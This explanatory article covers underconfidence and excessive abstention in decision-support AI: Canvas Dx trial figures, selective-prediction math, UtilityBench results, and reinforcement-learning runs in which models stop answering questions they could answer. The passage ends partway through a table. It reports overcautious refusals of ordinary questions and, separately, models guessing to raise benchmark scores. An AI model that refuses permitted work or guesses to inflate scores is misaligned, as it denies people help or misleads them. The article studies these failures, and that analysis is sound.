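# Underconfidence and Excessive Abstention in Decision-Support AI

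## What underconfidence and excessive abstention mean

Decision-support AI is software that gives a person a prediction, recommendation or estimate and leaves the decision to that person. Examples include programs that mark suspicious areas on a scan, risk scores on a loan officer's screen and chatbots that physicians consult about a dose. In US health regulation, *Decision Support*, a page from the federal office for health information technology (ONC), defines predictive decision support as technology that derives relationships from training data and produces a "prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation, or analysis". Much of the worry about such systems concerns overconfidence, which means giving wrong answers with too much assurance. Underconfidence and excessive abstention are the opposite failure, in which the system withholds answers that would have helped, qualifies them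 until they give no guidance, or states less confidence than its record supports.

Suppose a diagnostic aid would be right about 85 of every 100 patients if it always answered, but it returns "uncertain, please review" for 70 of them. A clinic that bought it to shorten a queue would still have to assess those 70 patients itself. Canvas Dx, a device from the US company Cognoa that helps clinicians diagnose autism in children aged 18 to 72 months, has produced similar figures. It combines a parent questionnaire, a clinician questionnaire and an analysis of two short home videos, and its output is positive, negative or indeterminate. *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence-based medical device for diagnosis of autism* (Megerian, Dey and colleagues, 2022) compared its outputs with specialists' diagnoses of 425 children. The output was indeterminate for 290 of them, and the device classified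 119 of the other 135 (88%) correctly.

It is hard to say whether those 290 non-answers were a fault. Megerian and colleagues report that without the indeterminate category, the device's sensitivity, the share of autistic children it identifies, would fall from 98.4% to 51.6%. This drop is weaker evidence for abstaining than it seems, because the 51.6% (63 of 122 children) comes from counting every autistic child with an indeterminate result as a missed diagnosis. It doesn't show how the algorithm would have done if it had answered.

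### Abstention, hedging and wide ranges

Abstention means that the system gives no answer on a case it was asked about. Deferral is abstention that passes the case to a person to decide, as happens when an autism result is indeterminate. Researchers often call the general technique selective prediction. In *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) describe it as scoring each prediction for reliability and hiding the unreliable ones.

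Coverage is the share of cases a system answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases. In the autism trial, coverage was 32% and selective risk was 12%. The two numbers need to be read together, because a system that can tell easy cases from hard ones can lower its selective risk by declining more of the hard ones. *Atrial Fibrillation Detection With an Analog Smartwatch* reports that a watch's sensitivity to atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, was 0.963 with inconclusive readings left out and 0.77 with them counted.

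Hedging means giving an answer but qualifying it so much that it gives little guidance. Human experts do this too. *Indeterminate CT reporting of adult acute appendicitis* found that 15.5% of radiologists' reports on patients with suspected appendicitis were indeterminate. The rate fell to 12.0% when the wording of the reports was reassessed against fixed levels of certainty, without another look at the images, so some of the apparent uncertainty came from phrasing.

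*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention in language models, uses "abstention" more broadly, for a spectrum that runs from outright refusal to expressions of uncertainty. The narrower usage is easier to measure, because anyone can count missing answers, while identifying a hedge requires judging how much guidance the answer still gives.

A system can also answer with a range or a list that is too wide to use. A forecast that a patient will stay in hospital for between 1 and 30 days is nearly always true but does not help anyone plan a ward. A prediction set, which is a list of candidate answers designed to contain the true one at a chosen rate, such as 95%, can have the same problem. A list of nine diagnoses may meet that rate without helping the doctor choose among them. This form is easy to overlook because the system's records contain no abstention.

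Non-answers can also be informative. *Integration of an FDA-Authorized Digital Autism Diagnostic Tool* (Resnik, Lane and Turnacioglu, 2026) describes how Canvas Dx now grades its indeterminate results as low, moderate or high. In the data that Cognoa used to develop the grades, 5% of children with a "low" result had autism, compared with 25% of those with a "moderate" result and 35% of those with a "high" one. About 27% of all children in the dataset had autism, so a "low" result makes autism much less likely, while a "moderate" result barely changes the probability.

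### Calibration and the answer threshold

Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. If a system gives 100 answers at 60% confidence and about 60 are correct, it is calibrated at that level. If 80 are correct, it is underconfident, and if 45 are correct, it is overconfident.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, apply the same idea to averages. The AI in their experiments was right on 70% of tasks, and they call it unconfident when its average stated confidence was 60% and overconfident when it was 80%. They worry that unconfident AI may lead to disuse, where people reject or ignore advice that would have helped them. Averages can mislead, though, since a system underconfident on easy cases and overconfident on hard ones may look calibrated overall.

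Whether a system abstains depends on both its stated confidence and its answer threshold, the probability of being correct above which it answers. A hypothetical example with 1,000 patients in three groups shows how the two interact. It compares two versions of the diagnostic aid introduced at the beginning. Both would give the same diagnoses, but they state different confidence in them.

| Patients | Share the aid would get right | Confidence, calibrated version | Confidence, underconfident version |
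|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 95% | 95% | 80% |
| 500 | 85% | 85% | 65% |
| 200 | 70% | 70% | 50% |

If both versions answered for all 1,000 patients, each would be right 85% of the time. Suppose the designers set the answer threshold at 90% for the calibrated version and 75% for the underconfident one. Each version then answers for only the first 300 patients and gets 15 of them wrong. Both return "uncertain, please review" for the other 700, so a doctor who sees only the outputs cannot tell the versions apart.

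The two versions need different repairs. In the calibrated version, the confidence figures are correct and only the threshold is open to debate. Lowering it to 80% would raise coverage from 30% to 80% and errors from 15 to 90, and someone has to decide whether the added coverage is worth the added errors. In the underconfident version, the designers accepted a 75% chance of being right, but the aid withholds 500 answers that are 85% reliable. Higher stated confidence still always goes with higher accuracy, so the designers can relabel 80% as 95%, 65% as 85% and 50% as 70% without changing the model.

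This kind of repair has worked on language models. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) cites a 2022 study by Kadavath and colleagues in which models looked miscalibrated after training on human feedback until the researchers adjusted a single "temperature", a number that stretches or compresses all the confidences together. Such an adjustment can't fix a system that ranks its cases badly.

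The aid would have correctly diagnosed 565 of the 700 patients it sends back, but that does not make 565 abstentions unnecessary, because nobody knows in advance which patients those are. An abstention is unnecessary if answering would have had the better expected outcome, with all costs counted, and that depends on who decides instead. Suppose a doctor working alone would be right about 80% of the middle group of 500. Sending them to the doctor then produces 100 errors where the aid would have made 75, and also takes up the doctor's time. If the doctor would be right about 95% of them, there are 25 errors, so the abstentions prevent 50 errors but require 500 reviews. The cost of abstention is the delay, human work, worse decisions or lost opportunity that results from not answering.

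Researchers often use a looser standard. Srinivasan, Hessel and colleagues (2024), in *Selective "Selective Prediction"*, study a system that answers questions about images. They treat its abstaining on many correct predictions as a sign of over-caution. To reduce this, they have the system look for more evidence in the image when its confidence is low and abstain only if it finds too little. The system can then answer more questions without a higher error rate.

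Canvas Dx seems to have had a threshold problem, at least in part. Its developers agreed with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that more than 65% of positive results and more than 85% of negative results had to be correct. In the trial the figures were 80.8% and 98.3%, which suggests that the device could have answered more often and still met the standard. Cognoa states, in a summary that FDA (2025) published with a later clearance, that adjusting the thresholds without changing the model can increase the number of definite results with no loss of accuracy. According to *Compact subsets of autism screening items predict clinical diagnoses*, a threshold change in 2023 did this.

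Later figures fit this account but don't prove it. The review *Digital Mental Health* reports definite results in 63% of 254 cases in ordinary use, with 92.4% of positives and 97.6% of negatives correct. In a specialist clinic studied by Resnik and colleagues, 22 of 28 children got a definite result. But 68% of the children in that clinic had autism, compared with 29% in the original trial. A positive result is more likely to be correct where the condition is more common, so the threshold cannot explain the whole change.

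A language model may have no working threshold to adjust. Moon told twelve versions of small open models to answer only if their probability of being correct exceeded a stated threshold. With the threshold at 75%, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. Larger models may do better. Moon notes that four leading models in earlier work by Kalai and colleagues did abstain more as the threshold rose.

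### Neighbouring problems

Frequent abstention can be the right response to a hard set of cases. Megerian and colleagues argue this for Canvas Dx, noting that 91% of the children with indeterminate results had at least one neurodevelopmental disorder and were therefore complex to assess. But in their data, 90% of the children who got a definite result (121 of 135) also had such a disorder. This weakens the argument, because having a disorder hardly distinguishes the two groups. Some of the 290 indeterminate cases may well have been too ambiguous for any reading of the same videos and questionnaires to settle, but the 91% figure doesn't establish how many.

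Low accuracy can look like underconfidence. When Moon forced the small models to answer every question, they got only 35% to 61% right, so a model that declined most of those questions may have known little. Such a system needs more knowledge or better data, and lowering its threshold for answering would add errors.

Refusing a request because it is harmful is also different from underconfidence. A chatbot that declines to help someone make a poison because of the potential harm may be entirely confident about the chemistry. Wen and colleagues distinguish three grounds for abstaining: nobody could answer the query as it stands, the model is not confident enough in its answer, or the query or answer conflicts with human values. Their formal scheme scores each ground between 0 and 1, and a zero on any of them is enough for a full refusal.

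### Whether abstention is the safe default

Many designers treat abstention as the safe choice whenever there is doubt. Megerian and colleagues call the indeterminate output a "risk control measure" that guards against known failures of machine learning and flags cases that need more expertise. Jabbour and colleagues describe a related motive, which is to avoid automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's advice when it is wrong. Withholding a prediction keeps it from misleading the doctor.

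Fear of blame might also lead a developer to prefer abstention, whether or not patients do better. A wrong diagnosis stays in the record under the product's name, and a parent or a court can point to it. If a child waits a year after an indeterminate result, the delay has several causes, and nobody is likely to log it as a software error.

The law also gives developers a reason to keep a clinician in charge. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets a 2016 statute that exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition, according to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), is that clinicians must be able to review the basis for a recommendation themselves, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. Developers whose software commits to one answer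 can be in a weaker legal position. Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* reports that the agency intends not to enforce the rules against software that gives a single clinically appropriate recommendation, but has not said that such software meets the conditions for the exemption.

Two studies also provide direct evidence of overconfidence. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) removed the correct option from clinical multiple-choice questions, leaving "insufficient information" as the right choice. The best-performing language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, chose it 38% of the time. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that leading models of the time struggled to abstain on most of its datasets, and that larger models were hardly better than small ones. Newer models have since overtaken the ones tested in both studies. The studies' measures also count only failures to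 abstain, so a model that abstained on every question would get a perfect score on the clinical test.

Abstaining is not automatically safe, because the case still needs a decision. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution*, the document in which the AI company Anthropic sets out how its Claude models should behave, that "unhelpfulness is never trivially 'safe'" and that failing to help usually has a downside, even where that downside is worth accepting. Anthropic sells these models and has a commercial interest in their being useful, but the argument does not depend on who makes it. *Patient-Led Smartwatch ECG Follow-Up Strategy After AF Ablation* reports that a smartwatch left 31% of 1,093 heart recordings unclassified. It labelled 119 of those only as "high heart rate", and experts had to read them to find that 68 showed atrial fibrillation.

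A non-answer leaves the patient no worse off than having no software only if people then decide as they would have done without it. Jabbour and colleagues tested that assumption on 259 clinicians and found that it did not fully hold. A system that asks for review on most cases may also produce alert fatigue, in which people pay less attention to warnings after seeing many that needed no action. The person who receives the case may not settle it either. Megerian and colleagues cite evidence that about 60% of US children who fail a developmental screening in primary care get neither a diagnosis nor a referral.

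In the autism trial, the device missed one case of autism and gave 15 false positives. It gave no answer for 58 autistic children. Specialists examined every child in the study, so those 58 got their diagnosis anyway. In ordinary practice, they would have faced a wait that can last 18 months.

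## The cost of answering and the cost of staying silent

A system that may decline cases trades some wrong answers for missing ones, and whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm each does. In papers from 1957 and 1970, C. K. Chow derived the best rule for declining a case in pattern-recognition machines such as character readers, assuming that the designer knows the true probabilities. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, called the exchange the risk-coverage trade-off and studied which combinations of error rate and coverage any system could reach. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) applied the technique to deep neural networks in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*.

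### Predictor, confidence score and threshold

Besides an answer threshold, selective prediction needs a predictor that answers each case and a confidence score that rates how far each answer can be trusted. Geifman and El-Yaniv used image classifiers, which give every possible label a number between 0 and 1, with the numbers adding up to 1. Their main confidence score was the largest of these numbers.

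The formulas for coverage and selective risk write f(x) for the prediction on case x and y for the truth. The selector g(x) is 1 if the system answers and 0 if it abstains, and the loss ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. With E standing for the average over all the cases the system will meet:

coverage: φ = E[g(x)]

selective risk: R = E[ℓ(f(x), y) · g(x)] ÷ φ

A designer can replace the 0-or-1 loss with one that grows with the harm an error causes. With either loss, an abstention adds nothing to the numerator of selective risk, so a system can trivially reach zero risk by abstaining every time, as El-Yaniv and Wiener point out.

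### Reading a risk-coverage curve

Lowering the threshold step by step traces a risk-coverage curve, usually with coverage on the horizontal axis and selective risk on the vertical axis. At the right end, the system answers everything, so the curve's height is the ordinary error rate. Further left, the system answers only its more confident cases, and the curve falls steeply if the confidence score is good. A flat curve means the score contains no information about which answers are right, and a curve that rises towards the left means the most confident answers are worse than average.

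Geifman and El-Yaniv measured points on such a curve for CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. They set the threshold on about 5,000 images and tested it on about 5,000 others.

| Error target | Coverage | Errors among answers |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 88.3% | 24.0% |
| 20% | 77.8% | 18.1% |
| 15% | 67.5% | 13.3% |
| 10% | 59.5% | 9.4% |
| 5% | 44.5% | 4.1% |
| 2% | 21.3% | 1.9% |

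The last step, tightening the target from 5% to 2%, has by far the worst tradeoff. It removes about 14 wrong answers and about 217 right ones per 1,000 images.

Some of that loss comes from the method's guarantee. The method allowed at most a 1 in 1,000 chance that the true error rate would exceed the target, so it had to leave a margin. At the 2% target, the error rate on the images used to set the threshold was only 1.2%. The margin grows when labelled cases are scarce. By the method's formula, a system with one fixed threshold and no errors needs 149 answered test cases before its developers can be 95% sure that its true error rate is below 2%, and 342 before they can be 99.9% sure. A hospital with a few hundred labelled scans may therefore have to accept low coverage even from a good model.

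*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to choose a point on the curve. Designers can cap the selective risk and maximise coverage, or set a minimum coverage and minimise the risk. Chow instead assigned costs to errors and abstentions and derived the threshold from them. Geifman and El-Yaniv prefer to cap the risk because costs are often hard to state, and they give the example of an autopilot handing control back to the driver.

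The costs of answering and of staying silent are hard to state, but setting an error target only hides them. Someone who picks a 2% target over a 5% target in the table gives up about 15 right answers for each wrong one avoided. They have decided, knowingly or not, that a wrong answer is at least about 15 times as bad as a right answer is good.

### Deriving the answer threshold

Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, set out the cost-based rule in a convenient form. A correct answer scores +1, a wrong one scores −L, and abstaining on a question that has an answer scores −C. If the system's answer has probability p of being correct, the expected score from answering is

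p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−L) = p(1 + L) − L.

Abstaining scores −C. Answering is at least as good when p(1 + L) − L ≥ −C, which rearranges to

p ≥ (L − C) / (1 + L).

Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and an error scores −9, so L = 9. If abstaining scores 0, the threshold for answering is 9/10, or 0.90. If each abstention scores −2, the threshold falls to 7/10, or 0.70. On 100 cases where the system has an 80% chance of being right, answering them all has an expected score of 80 − (20 × 9) = −100. Abstaining on them all scores 0 in the first setting and −200 in the second, so the system should abstain in the first and answer in the second, even though its reliability is the same.

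When C is at least as large as L, the threshold is zero or lower and the system should always answer, since even an answer certain to be wrong is penalized no more than an abstention. If there are only two possible answers and the system picks the likelier one, a smaller C is enough to rule out abstention, because p is always at least one half and the threshold only has to fall to one half. With L = 9, it does so when C reaches 4.

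Chow's rule is equivalent to this one but is expressed in losses. It assigns a loss of 0 to a correct answer, r to a rejection and e to an error, and accepts a case when p ≥ 1 − r/e. Compared with a correct answer, an abstention loses 1 + C and an error loses 1 + L. Substituting these for r and e gives the threshold above.

The formula needs an accurate p, so an underconfident system will withhold too much even if its designers have chosen L and C perfectly.

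A threshold also applies to each case separately, while an error target applies to the average of all the answers, and confusing the two leads to excessive caution. In the earlier example of 1,000 hypothetical patients, a calibrated diagnostic aid is 95% reliable on 300, 85% on 500 and 70% on 200. A designer who wants at most 12% of answers to be wrong might set the threshold at 88%. The aid would then answer for 300 patients, with an error rate of 5%. A threshold of 85% would let it answer for 800 and still meet the target, with an error rate of 11.25%.

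### When a person takes the case

If abstention means deferral, C depends largely on the person who receives the case. Suppose that person is right with probability q, and that the review costs w in labour and delay, measured on the same scale as L. Deferring then scores q(1 + L) − L − w, and the system should answer when

p ≥ q − w / (1 + L).

The system should answer when its probability of being right is at least the reviewer's, minus an allowance for the work saved. If L = 9 and the reviewer is right 95% of the time and costs 1 per case, the threshold is 0.85. The allowance shrinks as errors become more serious, because the labour saved then matters less relative to a mistake. The value of q must be the reviewer's reliability on the kind of case that the system defers, which may be much lower than their reliability on cases in general.

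A model errs on 150 of 1,000 cases when it has to answer them all. When it is allowed to abstain, it answers 400 with 8 errors and passes the other 600 to people. Its selective risk falls from 15% to 2%, but its other 142 errors were all among the 600 cases it passed on. Deferral therefore reduces the total number of errors only if people err on fewer than 142 of those 600 cases, or 23.7%. These figures exclude any delay or labour that deferral adds.

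If people err on 15% of the 600 cases they review, they make 90 errors and the total falls from 150 to 98, which works out to between 11 and 12 reviews for each error avoided. If they err on 25%, they make 150 errors and the total rises to 158. A reviewer who is wrong on only 10% of ordinary cases might well be wrong on 25% of these, since the model answers the easier ones.

Even when deferral passes this test, many of the deferrals may be unnecessary. Suppose the model would make 30 errors on the 300 deferred cases nearest the threshold and 112 on the other 300, while people err on 20% of each group. Deferring all 600 gives 128 errors (8 from the model and 120 from people). If the model answers the nearest 300, the total falls to 98 (8 + 30 + 60) and people have half as many cases to review. A before-and-after comparison would show errors falling from 150 to 128, but it would not show that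 the threshold was too high.

A developer could truthfully describe this model as 98% accurate on the cases it answers, but so could the developer of a model that answered only 50 of the 1,000 cases and got one wrong. To judge either model, a buyer also needs to know the share of cases it answers, the error rate it would have if it answered all of them, and the error rate of whoever decides the rest.

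### Strict targets and weak ranking

The shape of the curve depends on how well the confidence score ranks right answers above wrong ones. With a perfect ranking, a model with 85% accuracy could answer 85% of cases with no errors. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measure how far real systems fall short of this ideal. They attribute the shortfall to five sources: outcomes that the available data cannot settle, a predictor that is too weak, ranking errors, small test samples, and a remainder that includes changes in the data after training. The first is not a fault in the system, because no score could separate two patients who have identical records but different illnesses.

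Ranking errors are different because a better score can reduce them. Rabanser and Papernot define the ranking error at a given coverage as the accuracy lost by picking the wrong cases to answer. They find that rescaling the confidence figures barely reduces this error, because the cases stay in nearly the same order. With a fixed threshold, rescaling can correct underconfidence by moving a system along its risk-coverage curve, but it does not improve the curve. Improving the ranking requires new information, such as richer features or the combined scores of several models.

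Poor ranking does the most damage when the error target is strict. Suppose 200 answers share the highest confidence score and 10 of them are wrong. The system can answer all 200 with a 5% error target but none with a 4% target, because no threshold separates the 10 wrong answers from the 190 correct ones.

Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, found this pattern in language models. Semantic entropy, a common confidence score, is calculated by asking a model the same question several times (ten in their study), grouping the replies by meaning and measuring how much they vary. Varied replies suggest a guess, but a model can also give the same wrong reply every time. On general-knowledge questions, many answers from the small model Qwen3 4B had an entropy of zero, some correct and some false. On biomedical questions,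 entropy-based scores could not bring the error rate of another small model, Ministral 8B, below 15% while it still answered a useful share of the questions.

Phillips and colleagues added a second signal, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal activity whether its answer will be correct. They then measured the average gap between the target and actual error rates, over targets from 5% to 30%. For Ministral on the biomedical questions, adding the classifier to the score that takes the least compute, which uses the probability of the words in a single answer, cut this gap from 19 percentage points to 7. Adding it to semantic entropy helped much less, cutting the gap from 7.1 points to 6.1. For Qwen on the same questions, the classifier widened the gap from 20 points to 39. Each test set had only 150 questions, and all four models were small (3 to 8 billion parameters),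 so the results are better evidence that the problem exists than that the classifier fixes it.

Developers can also train a model to rank its own answers. In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards outputs that earn a reward. The model states a confidence with each answer, and the training procedure pools many answers and sorts them by confidence. A right answer earns a reward and a wrong one an equal penalty, and both are larger the higher the answer ranks in confidence. In a pool of five answers, the least confident one would gain or lose 0.2 and the most confident one about 2.3.

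They compared training for ranking with two other forms of training, one that rewards only correctness and one that also rewards calibration. On questions that require combining several facts, the most confident tenth of answers was 66% correct after training for ranking, 53.5% after training for calibration and 45.5% after training for correctness alone. The model trained for calibration was by far the best calibrated, but its average stated confidence was 45% on questions that all three models got right and 39% on questions that all three got wrong. A model that is right on 42% of questions and states 42% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for choosing which questions to answer.

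Luo and colleagues conclude that calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for selective prediction. This holds when developers can tune the threshold on labelled cases. A designer who calculates the threshold from L and C also needs calibrated probabilities, but can get them afterwards by relabelling the confidence scores if the ranking is good.

Better ranking still left coverage low on a hard test. Luo and colleagues took models that were right on 57% to 59% of questions from medical licensing exams and required 75% accuracy on the questions they answered. The model trained only for correctness could not reach 75% at any threshold. The model trained for calibration answered 1.4% of the 1,273 test questions (about 18) and got 72.2% of them right, one correct answer short of the target. The model trained for ranking met the target, with 78.9% correct, but answered only 3% (about 38).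 The one-answer margin makes the comparison between the last two models weak, but coverage was clearly low for both. Luo and colleagues expect a stronger model or a better confidence score to raise it.

### UtilityBench

Most tests of selective prediction penalize all errors equally. UtilityBench, which Lei and colleagues published in October 2026, gives each question its own error penalty, L. Half of its 15,000 questions have a known answer and come from 17 existing test sets in areas including medicine, law and programming. The other half come from AbstentionBench and lack necessary information or rest on a false premise, so the model should refuse to answer and scores +1 if it does.

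To set the costs, language models compared the questions in groups of four. In each group they picked the questions on which a wrong answer would do the most and the least harm to an ordinary adult who relied on it. A statistical model turned these choices into a continuous scale, on which Lei and colleagues set the median cost at 2. The costs run from 0.07 to 105, with a mean of 5.1. When 25 graduate students made the same kind of comparison for 1,500 questions, the correlation between their ranking and the language models' was 0.71. This is fair support for the order of the costs, but it does not validate their size, which depends on the choice of 2 for the median and on how the statistical model spaces the rest.

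Lei and colleagues tested 20 models, telling each to answer only if it had enough information and was confident. The overall score, UtilityAUC, runs from 0 to 1. It averages the value of a model's responses as they progressively replace abstentions, starting with those the model ranks highest. In the main comparison, the ranking only separated answers from refusals, and the penalty for refusing an answerable question was C = 2. Four models show the range of behaviour. Their shares of wrong and declined answers are calculated by subtraction from the published rates.

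| Model | UtilityAUC | Answerable: right | Answerable: wrong | Answerable: declined | Refusal needed, but answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.823 | 61.7% | 15.6% | 22.7% | 8.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.813 | 71.9% | 18.4% | 9.7% | 13.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.779 | 70.0% | 18.0% | 12.0% | 18.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.730 | 75.0% | 22.3% | 2.7% | 37.6% |

Gemini 3.6 Flash had the highest score of the 20 models, although GPT-5.6 Sol answered far more questions and got more of them right. This is not clear evidence in favor of caution, because results differ between the two halves of the benchmark.

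Gemini declined more than a fifth of the questions in the answerable half, and its selective risk was only slightly lower than Sol's (20% against 23%). Sol answered about 1,500 more of these questions than Gemini, giving about 1,000 more right answers and 500 more wrong ones. By the threshold formula with C = 2, answers that are right two-thirds of the time are worth giving as long as L is below about 7.9, well above the benchmark's mean cost. Lei and colleagues' breakdown by subject fits this estimate. Sol's readiness to answer helped in subjects where errors had a low cost, and Gemini's caution was worth more where the cost was high.

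Most of Gemini's lead seems to come from the other half, where Sol gave about 2,800 answers to questions that called for a refusal and Gemini gave about 600. One of these questions, with an error cost of 14.6, asked which of four drugs was best for a 51-year-old woman with trembling hands but gave no diagnosis. Sol chose propranolol and Gemini declined to answer.

The result therefore depends heavily on half the questions calling for a refusal. If every mistake counted the same, Sol would take the right action more often than Gemini wherever fewer than about 31% of questions called for one. Few decision-support tools are likely to find that half their cases have no answer, though a public chatbot that receives vague medical questions may come closer to that share than a program that reads complete scans.

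Gemini's caution also led to refusals that nothing in the scoring can justify. It declined a question that described two drinks, called both cocktails, and asked what kind of drink they had in common. The error cost was 1.07, so with C = 2 the threshold is below zero and even a blind guess would have been better than declining. The same is true of any answerable question with an error cost of 2 or less. Gemini also declined to say when evidence is hearsay, which is a standard legal definition. Gemini 3 Flash scored almost as well overall while declining fewer than half as many answerable questions, so a high score did not require this much refusal.

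Settings changed the results considerably. In the main comparison, each model ran with its reasoning switched off or at the lowest level. Switching it on for DeepSeek V4 Flash raised its accuracy on answerable questions by 18 percentage points but lowered its rate of correct refusals by 17 points, so its overall score barely changed. Asking models to consider the consequences of an error before answering had inconsistent effects. Asking them to state their confidence helped in every comparison Lei and colleagues ran, because the scoring could then rank each model's answers by confidence instead of treating them all alike.

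The value of C also affects how the 20 models rank. Lei and colleagues recalculated the ranking for values of C from 0 to 64, using the same responses. The order changed little between 0.5 and 4, more from 8, and substantially from 16 onwards. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which answered the smallest share of questions, ranked near the top when refusals carried no penalty and fell as the penalty increased, while GPT-5.6 Sol rose.

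## Why language models abstain and hedge in the wrong places

Most tests of language models, unlike UtilityBench, give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so guessing can raise a score but never lower it. Suppose a model is sure to get 700 of 1,000 questions right and has a 20% chance on each of the other 300. If it declines those 300, it scores 700 and makes no errors. If it guesses, it scores about 760, makes about 240 errors and ranks higher.

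Kalai and colleagues made this argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They reviewed ten influential evaluations and found that only one, WildBench, gives any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gives only a little. Developers pay attention to such tests; Google, for example, reported results on several of them for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The review is good evidence about what developers have an incentive to build, but it doesn't measure how much of any model's guessing comes from that incentive.

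Their remedy is to state the scoring rule in the question. In the version they published in *Nature* in 2026, a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention t, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the probability of being correct is above t. They tried the rule on four leading models. The models abstained more as t rose, but Moon reports that at thresholds of 75% and 90% all four scored lower than a model that always abstained. A model that answers a share φ of the questions with accuracy a scores φa + (1 − φ)t on average, which is below t exactly when a is below t. So at the 90% threshold, fewer than 90% of each model's answers were right.

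*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan et al., 2026) cites a 2025 comparison of more than 36 models that gave one point for a right answer and subtracted one for a wrong answer. At least 33 of the models scored below zero, which means they gave more wrong answers than right ones. Newer models differ widely. In UtilityBench, Gemini 3.6 Flash declined about eight times as many answerable questions as GPT-5.6 Sol.

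### Training that rewards abstention

Several research groups have put error penalties into training. In reinforcement learning, the model earns 1 point for a right answer, loses L points for a wrong one and gets 0 for abstaining. A model that maximized its expected score would learn to answer only when its probability of being right exceeded L/(1 + L). Che and colleagues showed that training in practice can instead teach a model to decline almost all questions, including ones it can answer.

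Suppose L is 4, which makes the threshold 80%. The model has a 95% chance of being right on half of the training questions and a 20% chance on the other half. Answering an easy question earns 0.75 points on average, and answering a hard one loses 3. The best policy is to answer the easy half and decline the rest. But the model's tendency to answer is partly shared across all questions. The losses on the hard half outweigh the gains on the easy half, so training lowers this shared tendency.

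The model might be expected to recover later by learning which questions are easy. The difficulty is that it learns about answering only from the answers it gives. If σ is its probability of answering a question and v is the same probability expressed as log-odds, each training step changes v in proportion to

σ(1 − σ) × [expected score from answering − β(v − v₀)].

The second term in the brackets is an anchor that developers add to keep a model close to its original behaviour. Here v₀ is the original value of v, and β sets the strength of the anchor. The factor σ(1 − σ), which multiplies both terms, is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand times. As the model answers less often, the reward for answering easy questions and the effect of the anchor both shrink. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from a negative number towards zero, which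 looks like progress to a developer who watches only that figure.

Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, with short factual questions. They mixed questions it usually got right with questions it usually got wrong, so that answering all of them lost points on average. They also had the model begin each reply by choosing whether to answer or refuse. They tracked 500 easy questions kept out of training. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it still got 94% to 97% of them right.

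In a paired set of runs, the reward signal was removed from the hard questions and everything else was kept the same. The median then stayed at 1.000, so the penalties on hard questions had caused the model to stop answering easy ones. A single run with the larger Qwen2.5-7B stopped answering just as quickly. It gave no answers for about 6,000 steps and then recovered unevenly, ending with a median probability of 1.0 but a mean of 0.65.

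A common training technique can also cause the opposite error. Developers often have the model reply to each question many times, then score each reply relative to the others and divide by how much the group's rewards vary. When a model rarely answers, most groups contain at most one answer among many abstentions, and the division cancels out the size of the penalty. In a group of 16, a lone wrong answer counts as −3.9 whether the penalty is 1 point or 9. The effective penalty becomes 1, which lowers the threshold to 50%. With a penalty of L = 4.5, intended to set the threshold at 82%, training would push the model to answer questions on which it is right only 50% to 82% of the time. Che and colleagues confirmed this by exact calculation and in a simplified training setup, though not by training a whole model.

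Che and colleagues fix this by removing abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports a confidence, and developers apply the threshold only when they deploy the model. Training rewards both correct answers and accurate confidence, with more weight on correctness. The extra weight matters because the usual score for confidence is 1 − (outcome − confidence)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% averages 0.79, while one that deliberately answers wrongly and reports 0% gets a perfect 1. With the combined reward, the 1.5B model's coverage rose from 47% to about 80% and its accuracy from 43% to 69%. They read the confidence from the model's internal activity and did not test confidence stated in words.

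They also built their mix of questions to meet the conditions for collapse. Two other projects, TruthRL and TIAR, used a penalty of 1 and reduced false answers without runaway refusal. Collapse requires the model's average accuracy on the training questions to be below the threshold, which a penalty of 1 sets at only 50%. Developers can therefore check for the danger in advance by comparing those two numbers. It is unknown how often the danger arises when commercial models are trained.

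### Prompts and stated thresholds

An organisation that uses a finished model usually can't retrain it, so it has to control abstention through the prompt. Moon's experiments show how poorly this can work. Moon tested three training stages of each of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, making twelve models in all. Each model answered 500 factual questions under the rule proposed by Kalai and colleagues, with and without one extra line: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows the share of questions that the finished versions declined, the average for all twelve models, and the results for Phi-4, a larger model that Moon tested separately.

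| Model | No extra line, 50% threshold | 75% | 90% | Extra line, 50% threshold | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 80% | 70% | 68% | 97% | 97% | 98% |
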